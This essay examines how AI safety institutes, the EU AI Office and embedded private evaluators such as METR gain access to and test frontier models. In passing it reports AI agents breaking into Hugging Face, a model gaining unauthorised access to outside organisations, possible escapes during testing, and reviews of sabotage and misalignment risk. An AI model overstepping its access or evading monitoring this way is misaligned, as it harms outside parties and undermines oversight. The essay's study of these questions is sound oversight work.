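When AI companies let outsiders test a frontier model before its release, they usually do so voluntarily. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it had given outside testers both early versions of its o3 model and the candidates for final release. The testers included the British and American institutes and private organisations. This access was generous, because an early version can reveal abilities that later safety training hides, but no American or British law requires companies to provide it.

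On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. One senior official also gave the reason "because they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

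The security argument is strongest for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had offered only to selected American organisations. If such a model can find unknown flaws in software, the government may want time to repair its own systems before anyone else has it. The argument is weaker for the three models that the companies launched on 22 September (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Kelly), because withholding a model from a friendly government's testers does little for security if the public gets it anyway.

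The claim that this was established policy is only partly convincing. The June executive order did provide for the US government to see the most capable models before any other partner. But the British institute had tested Mythos and Fable before they launched that month, so American priority had not always prevented British access.

Anthropic appears to have complied. It had kept Mythos 5.1 from the institute earlier in September, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. OpenAI declined to comment, and nobody has established what it withheld. The White House had only made a request, but Anthropic would have found it hard to refuse a government that had recently blocked its models.

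On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The 17 days are the time between two newspaper reports. The real gap was probably longer, at least for Anthropic, because it had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

The practical loss is hard to measure. The UK institute had itself paused its riskiest cyber tests until 1 October, so it could not have run its full programme for part of that time anyway. By November it was again testing new OpenAI models before launch. But it can no longer catch flaws before launch in any model released in the meantime.

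The episode also exposed a weakness that more British funding can't fix. The UK has the better-funded institute, but the companies that build the leading models are American and must deal with the US government first. A good working relationship between a British tester and a Californian developer is of little use if the US government objects.

### What could a British law do?

Members of the House of Lords, Parliament's upper house, had been asking for the institute to have stronger powers before the dispute. In a June exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, one member said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch. The member said that some of these could have let users extract instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic went ahead with the release anyway. The member wanted the institute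 to have a legal power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested the models beforehand.

The example is less decisive than it sounds. The institute has defeated the safeguards of every system it has tested, so a law that blocked any model with a known weakness would block all of them. How much work each weakness took to find also matters, as does whether Anthropic fixed it before the launch. Parliament would have to set a limit on the remaining risk, or appoint someone to set it.

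In August Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). UC Today's *Could the UK Tighten AI Regulation?* reports that he said the government would consider compulsory testing if existing arrangements failed to provide adequate safeguards. The September request is a fair example of such a failure.

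Voluntary testing has advantages. A company that trusts the testers may give them early versions, turn off safeguards and explain odd results. If the law required testing, the company might hand over only what the law listed. A badly written law could also require a fixed list of tests that newer models make useless within a year.

A law would help most if a company decided to stop sharing its models for testing. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and the EU already has legal powers over companies that sell general-purpose models in its market. But such a condition would not have secured access to Mythos 5.1, which was not on sale in Britain. And if American officials forbade a company to share a model that British law required it to submit, the company could obey both governments only by not selling the model in Britain. An agreement with the US government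 would help more in that case than a new British power.

### Former colleagues, shares and secrets

The institutes also depend on AI companies for staff. Christiano and the British institute's Jade Leung had both worked at OpenAI, and Burns had worked at two of the main developers. This creates conflicts of interest, because a tester may own shares in a company whose models she tests, feel loyal to former colleagues there, or hope for a job there.

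Shares are the easiest conflict of interest to deal with. Ian Hogarth sold his stake in Anthropic to remove his. US law generally makes it a crime for federal officials to work on matters that affect their own financial interests. Such rules are clear, and outsiders can check whether people follow them, but following them can be expensive. Someone who has spent five years at an AI company may hold most of her savings in its shares and be unable to sell them quickly.

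Friendships and future jobs are harder to regulate. An institute could keep staff who came from a developer away from that company's models, but there are only a few leading developers, and the people who know a company's systems best are often those who used to work on them. Such a rule would be especially difficult for the American centre, which by Transformer's count has less than a third of the British institute's staff. A waiting period before testers could join a developer would reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but it would also make a government job less attractive to people who have already accepted a large pay cut.

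The usual reply to these worries is that the institutes have nowhere else to find staff, which is largely true for the most specialised work. A handful of companies have the most capable models and run the largest experiments, and university researchers have rarely seen a frontier model before its release. If the institutes had refused to hire from industry, they would have been more independent but much less able to find flaws in a developer's account.

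Not every job at a specialist institute requires industry experience. The institutes also need biologists, security specialists and statisticians, whom they can find in hospitals, intelligence agencies and universities. The need for industry experience also doesn't justify keeping conflicts of interest private. An institute could publish its senior staff's former employers, remaining shares and next jobs without losing anyone's skills.

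There is little evidence so far that former colleagues go easy on one another. The British institute supported the most severe cyber rating for two OpenAI models, although one of its senior leaders had worked at OpenAI. The commercial tester Irregular was more doubtful about the rating for the first model. This is a single case, and an overly favourable test result would be much harder to spot.

The removal of Burns shows the opposite danger, that governments will turn away experts because of their ties to AI companies. If the White House did remove him because of Anthropic, it did so while the centre still needed a leader, and it may have discouraged other candidates from the company. Anthropic is one of the few places where people learn to test frontier models, so excluding its former staff would shrink an already small field.

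Institutes must also accept some secrecy in return for access. People who leave an AI company must usually still protect its confidential information, so a former employee may recognise a problem from her old job but be unable to tell her new colleagues how she knows. Testers also learn details of unreleased models that companies want to keep from rivals and attackers. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, but the public can't tell whether it is justified or just convenient for the companies and institutes without knowing the rules. The Commerce Department made that harder in May when it took the details of its testing agreements offline without giving a reason.

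### Private testers inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six employees of METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, access similar to that of its own staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Neither government institute is known to have such access.

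Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says independent evaluation is meant to close the gap between what a company knows about its systems and what outsiders know. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess. It is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but METR has more access and broader rights to publish than its other evaluators.

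This arrangement grew out of several lighter ones. Sato, who works at METR, listed what METR had removed from its public report on GPT-5, including extracts from the model's reasoning and details of a checklist of assurances. He said that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions and that the report was not meant as formal oversight.

METR's later work went beyond single products. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating companies gave METR their most capable internal models and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public facts could appear in the public version. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a launch. This avoids the problem the biosecurity board had with bird flu research, which it saw only after the dangerous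 part was finished.

METR also began to check Anthropic's own risk assessments. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version, saw a draft of the company's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In another review, METR (2026) read an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and judged whether Anthropic's public reasons for its cuts were good.

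METR has been willing to criticise Anthropic. In October 2026 it reviewed the company's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. METR thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples withheld from the public, METR also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

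The next assessment showed the limits of this access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI's help with the research was probably the main reason. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

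Anthropic said the removed information could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing information that speeds it up would be too. But a company that wanted to protect a commercial lead would say the same thing. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed information. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

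That list helps, but readers still can't check the reasoning. According to METR, much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to weigh it. Another team might have reached a different conclusion from the same material. A minister who relies on the report is therefore taking METR's word as well as the developer's.

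In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR can't be independent of a company that gives it desks and laptops. He says METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic could not take away. He points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He argues that an accountant with ties that close would probably have to give up the audit.

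This criticism is persuasive about METR's power but less so about its results. METR's October review is hard to reconcile with the idea that friendly relations had made METR uncritical. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, which makes the new arrangement sound stronger than it is. Bank supervisors are there by law and can order a bank to change its conduct, while METR can only write about what it sees.

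METR has money of its own, which makes it easier to walk away from a bad agreement. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That is about seven times the American centre's regular annual budget, though the commitments may cover several years. METR reported on the same page that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and probed its systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with access to several companies' secrets is an attractive target, which gives developers a fair reason to limit what it holds.

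OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements to embed METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each has an agreed area of work and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Using four organisations reduces the risk that one group's blind spot goes unnoticed. METR's presence at both companies should let it compare them, but a mistake in its methods could affect the assessment of two leading developers.

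| Tester | Who can limit or delay what it publishes | Who can end its work |
|---|---|---|
| UK institute | The institute itself, and ministers | Ministers can close it. Developers can stop sharing models, sometimes because Washington asks them to |
| US centre | The White House, which halted its reports in June 2026 | The administration can reorganise it, Congress can stop its funding, and developers can withdraw their models |
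| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic can require cuts but can't veto a report. METR can disclose that cuts were made | Anthropic can withdraw access |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI can remove confidential information and request a delay | OpenAI can withdraw access |

The private testers have published terms, and METR can tell readers when a company has cut something important. The American centre currently has no comparable public right to disclose cuts by the White House. But a government could in principle pass a law giving its own institute access to every developer, including those that would never invite METR in.

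For now, fear of embarrassment is mainly what keeps a company from ending its work with evaluators. Anthropic and other developers have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact in which they promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Associated Press reported that, as of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether they kept that promise.

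## Do institutes with wider remits or legal powers keep their expertise?

The EU has given its AI testers the legal powers that the British and American institutes lack. They work in the AI Office, which the European Commission set up in 2024 to enforce the AI Act and promote AI in Europe. The office took about 18 months to find a head for its safety unit, which suggests that legal powers are not enough to attract specialists.

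### Which powers apply now

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models are stricter for the most capable ones, which it describes as carrying "systemic risk". Developers of those models must assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then, according to European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it has been able to:

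- demand information from a developer
- get access to a model in order to evaluate it
- require the developer to reduce a risk
- have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled
- fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, delayed other parts of the Act but did not change these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* had predicted this during the negotiations. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the new dates for the delayed parts.

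| Part of the Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | In force since February 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | In force since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| Labels for AI-generated content | In force since August 2026, with extra time until 2 December for older systems |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | In force since 2 December 2026 |
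| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment tools | Delayed until December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products | Delayed until August 2028 |

The office also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The panel can formally alert it to a dangerous model, which is one of the legal grounds for an evaluation, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to do this work. The office therefore combines a team of testers with something like a generalist body's expert panel. It is too early to say how well this works, because the panel first met only in the summer of 2026.

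### A slow way to hire people

Published figures for the safety unit differ. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament earlier in 2026 that the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit at 36 people in late July. The two counts probably treated temporary staff or people about to start differently, though the unit may have shrunk just before its powers began. On either count, it probably has between 20 and 40 technical staff, compared with more than 100 at the UK institute.

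Senior posts at the EU's AI Office stayed empty for a long time. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit got its first permanent head in December 2025. Delescluse had two decades of experience in digital policy. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still vacant a year later. The adviser was supposed to guide the office's testing, so the office spent most of its preparation time without that guidance. By August 2026 it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

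Pay is part of the problem. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in 2025 that the office was offering $55,000 to $120,000 a year, while the UK institute's top rate is about $195,000. The pay gap is smaller after tax, because EU staff pay relatively little. A British tester on £145,000 (about $195,000) keeps roughly £89,000, or about $120,000. Pay therefore explains less of the difference in staff numbers than it first seems to, at least for the best-paid jobs.

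The hiring rules look more important. The Commission can employ only EU citizens, and Transformer also described informal pressure to balance the nationalities. The UK institute can take people of nearly any nationality for many of its technical jobs. European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows how a specialist gets in:

1. She registers in the EU's recruitment database and separately fills in a form expressing interest.
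2. The office stores the form until a suitable post becomes vacant.
3. If she is among the best matches, it may invite her to sit a computer-based test, an interview or both.
4. She must know one official EU language thoroughly and a second well enough for the job.
5. If she succeeds, she gets a one-year contract, which the office can extend to six years in total.

In 2025 the hiring process took several months, according to Transformer, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The six-year limit also means the office must eventually lose people on these contracts or find them a different kind of post, although six years is three times as long as the UK institute's special appointments.

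In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. Months after that deadline it reported "more than 140", so it either hired fewer people than planned or lost some existing staff. At least two of its staff moved to the UK institute in 2025. One of the office's early safety specialists had come from the UK institute, but that institute could offer higher pay and faster hiring, even though it had no legal powers.

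The Commission expects to add about 40 posts to its safety and compliance units in 2027, if the budget allows. Some of these are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff. The two units together had 71 people in the summer, so even if nobody left, they would have about 110. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has said they need at least 200. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

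### Testing by contract

The clearest public example of the office testing models itself is from July 2025, when it and two other bodies ran the cyber security part of an international exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The office is not known to have published anything like the UK institute's reports on individual frontier models.

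The European Commission's AI Office has turned to contractors for most of its specialised work. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender in six parts, five of which covered particular dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and wider social risks. The part on weapons of mass destruction went to a group led by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Over three years, the group will study how an attacker might use a model, build tests and assess frontier models for the office (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026)). The consultancy Technopolis Group announced that it had won the part on social risks (*AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*).

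Using contractors is a sensible way for the AI Office to get biologists and weapons experts quickly, since contractors can hire whom they like. The US Office of Technology Assessment also relied on contractors, and it produced competent estimates because its own analysts could compare and criticise their work. The AI Office's staff will likewise need to be able to tell a weak test from a strong one. Otherwise the office will depend on contractors instead of developers.

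The contractors may also have ties to the companies. SecureBio, a partner in the FAR.AI group, is also an outside evaluator for Anthropic. That gives it useful experience of the company's models, but it means the EU is paying SecureBio to help judge one of SecureBio's clients. The AI Office seems aware of the general problem, because it has held a workshop, described in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on how qualified and independent outside evaluators should be.

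### Does legal power replace goodwill?

The European Commission had no enforceable powers yet during the dispute over Anthropic's Mythos model in the spring of 2026. It tried for weeks to get access and failed, while OpenAI voluntarily shared a cyber security version of its own model, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the powers arriving in August would secure access if the EU needed it (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

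The US government was also an obstacle. In the Miami Herald's *EU braces for talks with Anthropic on access to Mythos AI model*, an insider said that EU access would probably need US government approval. Anthropic later offered the model to the EU's cyber security agency. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reported that, on 1 July, the Commission said the agency still had no working access after an American export ban. The US had lifted its restrictions by mid-July. Neither a European fine nor a British testing law could overcome an American ban.

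The Act also has the same gap as a British law that covered only models on sale. Its duties apply to models that a developer puts on the EU market, and Anthropic had given the first version of Mythos only to a small group of mostly American companies.

The powers have been more useful for getting answers. On 24 August, three weeks after they took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Developers of the most capable models got extra questions about how they handle systemic risk. OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face that summer, and an Anthropic model had gained access to three outside organisations without permission. The office's requests to the two companies concerned these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests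 to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says that the office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. This is the best evidence that the legal powers help, because an institute without them would have had to rely on those disclosures.

Three months later, in November, the Commission was still asking quite basic questions: how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing (Euronews (2026), in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*). Regnier had insisted in September that the Act was fully enforced and that the Commission could even recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*), but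 the Commission has not tested that power on a frontier model.

The office also has to know whether an answer is true. Suppose a company with a turnover of €50 billion is tempted to give a misleading answer. Then

expected fine = d × F

where F is the fine and d is the chance that the office detects and proves the deception. The maximum F is 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion. If d is 50%, the company can expect to lose up to €750 million, but if d is 2%, the figure is €30 million, which may be less than the cost of delaying a launch by a week. Parliament and governments set the maximum fine, but the chance of detection depends on the office's engineers. A legal power is therefore worth much less to a body that can't check what it receives.

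At present, much depends on developers' own claims. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies still largely decide what counts as "safe", what makes a test conclusive and when to stop testing, and that they don't have to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public classification of such choices so that the office can compare companies. An open letter from three campaign groups, which Uuk also summarises, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and test results. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the companies, much as METR's staff now work inside Anthropic.

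The Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its powers where those discussions fall short, which is normal for a regulator. The law has made it harder for companies to refuse the office, but the office still learns more from those that cooperate.

### Eight other arrangements

Most other governments have built something smaller. An unknown entry in this table does not mean zero.

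| Country | Host body | Remit | Technical staff | Budget | Access to models | Published evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Evaluation methods, guidance and standards | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint exercises |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Testing, safe design and policy research | Unknown | S$50 million for the centre as a whole | Unknown | Joint exercises, as a co-leader |
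| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluation, research and policy | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint exercises |
| Canada | Federal innovation department, with public research bodies | Mainly research on AI safety | Unknown | C$50 million over five years | Unknown | Joint exercises |
| France | No new body; existing agencies coordinated by the prime minister's security secretariat and the economy ministry | Evaluation, security and support for regulation | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Joint exercises |
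| India | IndiaAI Mission in the IT ministry | Research projects at partner institutions | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Testing and advice to regulators | Unknown | A$29.9 million, announced in 2025 | Unknown | Joint exercises |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and institutes | Research and international exchange | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown for the association itself |

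In May 2024, Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre founded two years earlier, as its AI safety institute. This avoided the need to recruit a new team, and the researchers could keep academic careers instead of becoming civil servants. The centre was soon helping to lead international tests. But an existing centre brings its existing interests. This one worked on technologies for trust, such as ways to share data without exposing private information, which is a different field from the study of engineered viruses. A government that wants a judgement on catastrophic risk would have to add people who know about such threats.

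India announced a more scattered design in January 2025. A hub in the IT ministry's AI programme sets the themes, and universities and other institutions do the research. This costs little, and the programme can survive the loss of one group. The early themes included bias and deepfakes, which matter a lot in a country with so many languages and internet users. But judging a new frontier model in the two weeks before its release takes biologists, hackers and machine-learning engineers working together. A developer would also probably hesitate to send an unreleased model to a dozen campuses. This design seems better suited to research than to quick judgments before a release.

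South Korea has gone furthest towards giving its institute a legal basis. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run one but does not require him to. That looks like weak protection given the history of the American biosecurity board, which the law did require.

### What the institutes learned by testing together

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. AISI's 2026 list of members includes neither India nor China. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate too. Britain became the network's coordinator,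 according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

The members ran three joint exercises before the change:

- In November 2024, the British, American and Singaporean institutes tried out shared tests on one open-weight model. This was mainly a pilot.
- In an exercise published in 2025, members tested how well two open-weight models followed safety rules in ten languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, according to Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. AI systems that graded the answers were also not equally reliable, so people had to check them.
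- In July 2025, members tested agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking (Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025)). They were mostly studying how to run such tests, and did not try to rank the models or estimate their danger.

The language exercise is a good example of what small institutes can add. A team in London would struggle to judge whether a refusal in Kiswahili or Malay was real, and a safeguard that works only in English offers little protection. Australia took part through CSIRO's Data61, a public research group, before it had its own institute.

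Pooling also gives more data. Testers need about 3/q clean runs to rule out a failure rate of q, so an institute that can do 300 runs can rule out a rate above about 1%. Ten such institutes pooling comparable runs could rule out a rate above about 0.1%.

That works only for chance errors. If each of k institutes makes an estimate with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, then

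variance of the average = σ² × [1/k + (1 − 1/k)ρ]

Averaging ten institutes' results cuts the typical error to about 32% of a single institute's if their errors are unrelated, but only to 74% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Institutes that share software and test questions will tend to make the same mistakes. If the questions miss the step that stops a real attacker, all ten institutes will miss it. Common methods make results comparable, which is the network's aim, but there is a good case for having one or two members deliberately run the test differently.

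Pooling doesn't solve the problem of access either. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a developer may not want ten governments to have an unreleased one, and the institutes can't easily share details of the most dangerous tasks. The most useful joint result on a frontier model so far, the assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability, came from only two institutes, the British and the American, and the model was publicly available. For now, a small institute can judge how a frontier model behaves in its own country's language and learn to read other people's results critically. It would have to rely on the British or American institute for most of its estimate of catastrophic risk, and the American institute has published very little since June.

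NIST (2026) said that the American centre would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as to promote good measurement. A small country relying on the measurements should know this, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### Do other goals crowd out safety?

The AI Office looks like the obvious example of an institute with a wider remit. One of its six units works on safety, with a bit over a quarter of the staff. Other units fund research, encourage companies to adopt AI and support projects in areas such as weather forecasting and cancer diagnosis, according to EUbusiness. The European Business Review complained in an opinion piece that headline staff numbers made the team enforcing the Act look bigger than it was. The complaint is fair, and the safety unit's headcount is a better comparison with the UK institute's 200 staff than the AI Office's total of 140.

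But the safety unit's small share of staff doesn't show that the share is shrinking, and nobody has published a consistent count of the unit over time. The known reasons for its slow growth are pay scales, citizenship rules and months of waiting, which would also have slowed an office that worked only on safety. The American centre has a narrower remit than the AI Office and has still had trouble with money and leadership.

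Wider goals may take up more of senior officials' attention. When the board of national governments that advises on the Act met in November 2026, it discussed industrial AI, small businesses and self-driving vehicles, along with a review of technical developments. Six weeks earlier, the Commission had faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The Commission wants European companies to use more AI, but it must also decide whether to recall a model they depend on, which an independent agency would find easier.

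The international network's new name is weaker evidence of a shift away from safety than it seems. Its members dropped the word "safety" and now concentrate on measurement, but two of their three exercises under the old name were also mostly about how to measure, and none estimated the chance of a catastrophe. In Brussels, the next round of hiring suggests the opposite of such a shift, since all of the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 are for enforcing the Act rather than promoting AI.

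## What do specialist institutes leave out that generalist bodies covered?

The AI Security Institute tests what a model can do for an attacker or by itself, but not whether a council's fraud-detection software accuses the wrong people. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation used to work on questions like that, and in 2023 at least two members of its board thought ministers were neglecting them in favour of more dramatic ones.

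### The objection from the old board

In June 2023 Neil Lawrence, the Centre's interim chair, wrote to the science secretary, Chloe Smith. He was worried about the direction of the public debate and warned her "against being drawn into simplistic narratives around existential threats" (Lawrence, 2023). He wanted ministers to get on with solutions already proposed, including the Online Safety Bill, a bill on competition in digital markets, and the transparency standard for public bodies' algorithms.

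Three months later, after ministers had closed the board, he told The Record that artificial general intelligence was a misleading way to frame the problem, and that even people who expected it had to say what regulators should do about it now. Another former member, speaking anonymously, said the Frontier AI Taskforce was focused on generative AI and on national security issues it had "yet to really define", while the Centre had worked on tools already in use. The Record gave as examples software for predicting welfare fraud and for analysing sexual crime convictions. The other six of the board's eight members may not have agreed.

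Lawrence called himself "very supportive" of approaches like the taskforce in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), the transcript of a September hearing, but he was more concerned about how its expertise would spread. An organisation can place specialists in the teams that do the everyday work, as Amazon did when he worked there, or gather them in a central group, which picks up the technology faster but struggles to pass it on to everyone else. The government's continuing shortage of digital staff fits that prediction, though it has other causes too.

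At the same hearing Baroness Harding pointed out that the taskforce's advisory board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society, and that Mary Warnock had been a philosopher. She doubted that AI researchers could build good safeguards on their own. Ian Hogarth, the taskforce's chair, replied that it was only 11 weeks old and that its board included a family doctor. He said running start-ups had taught him that "if you try to do everything at once, you tend to do nothing", and that security had to come first because the consequences of failure there could be so serious.

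Later events have supported Hogarth's choice of dangers. In 2023 they were mostly hypothetical, and Lawrence could fairly ask what anyone should do about them. By the end of 2026, models could break into a fairly well-protected network, and agents had acted against real people during tests.

Everyday use of AI still causes harm, and some of that harm could be catastrophic. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes British legislators as caught between preventing future catastrophe and addressing present harm. One of its examples of present harm is a false intelligence report, produced with AI, that could have escalated into war. A test of a model's hacking skills would not catch that kind of mistake. Someone would have to study how analysts use the system and how they check its output, much as Denmark's council did for officials who assess the facts of a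 case.

Lawrence has since turned to missed benefits in *AI Policy's Missing Half* (2026), which argues that almost everyone advising the government sells computing infrastructure, builds models or runs platforms, so ministers rarely hear from the people who might use them. His counterexample is South Cambridgeshire District Council, where planning staff are designing and running their own AI tools with help from university researchers. The AI Barometer treated failure to use AI as a risk in 2020, but the institute's tests for dangerous capabilities don't measure it.

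### How bias left the remit

The British government began with a broader idea of AI safety. When it launched the institute in 2023, it said that governments needed "technical and sociotechnical expertise", which includes knowledge of how people and organisations use a system. After the Bletchley summit, Matt Clifford, who had helped organise it, told MPs that he considered unacceptable bias in an AI system a safety risk, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

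In February 2025 the science secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to look at how to stop people using AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

Ten days later Kyle explained the change to a Commons committee. He gave three reasons:

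- Over the previous 18 months, AI systems had become clearly better at things that matter for national security.
- The new focus matched what the public expected of such a body.
- His department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports people developing remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance.

The institute's own tests support the first reason. Kyle offered no evidence for the second. The third is weak because neither helping people develop remedies nor encouraging a market in AI checks gives anyone the job of finding out whether leading models discriminate. The assurance team was also a remnant of the Centre, which the government had split up only the month before.

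Fortune (2025) asked the government who would monitor bias instead and had received no reply when it published. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent body that studies how data and AI affect society, told LBC he was "deeply concerned". He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms.

The institute may not have given up much work. Kyle said at the time that its work wouldn't change, and Hogarth said it had focused on security from the start. It has also kept some research on wider social effects. In December 2025 AISI reported that more than a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and that people were increasingly trusting AI agents with tasks such as transferring assets. The main effect of the change was probably to stop the institute from expanding into research on whether AI systems treat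 some groups of people worse than others.

### Does a test of the model show that it is safe?

The fullest case against relying on model tests comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute. Shortly before the Bletchley summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) argued that many risks depend on how a particular system works in a particular setting, and not on the capabilities of the model underneath. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) applied this to the UK institute, drawing on interviews with dozens of people who work on testing AI. The argument runs as follows:

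1. Developers can game a test by training the model on the questions, or by choosing the tests that suit them.
2. Small changes made after a test can alter a model's behaviour and undo its safeguards. The testers may therefore examine one version while the public gets another.
3. Safety depends on who uses a system and for what. A regulator can judge a cancer drug because it knows roughly who will take it and why, but developers can build almost anything on a language model.
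4. The institute should therefore work with the regulators of each sector to test real products. It could start with Red Box, an AI tool the government was then piloting.
5. Companies can refuse all of this unless the law compels them. The institute and the regulators need powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block releases that look too dangerous.

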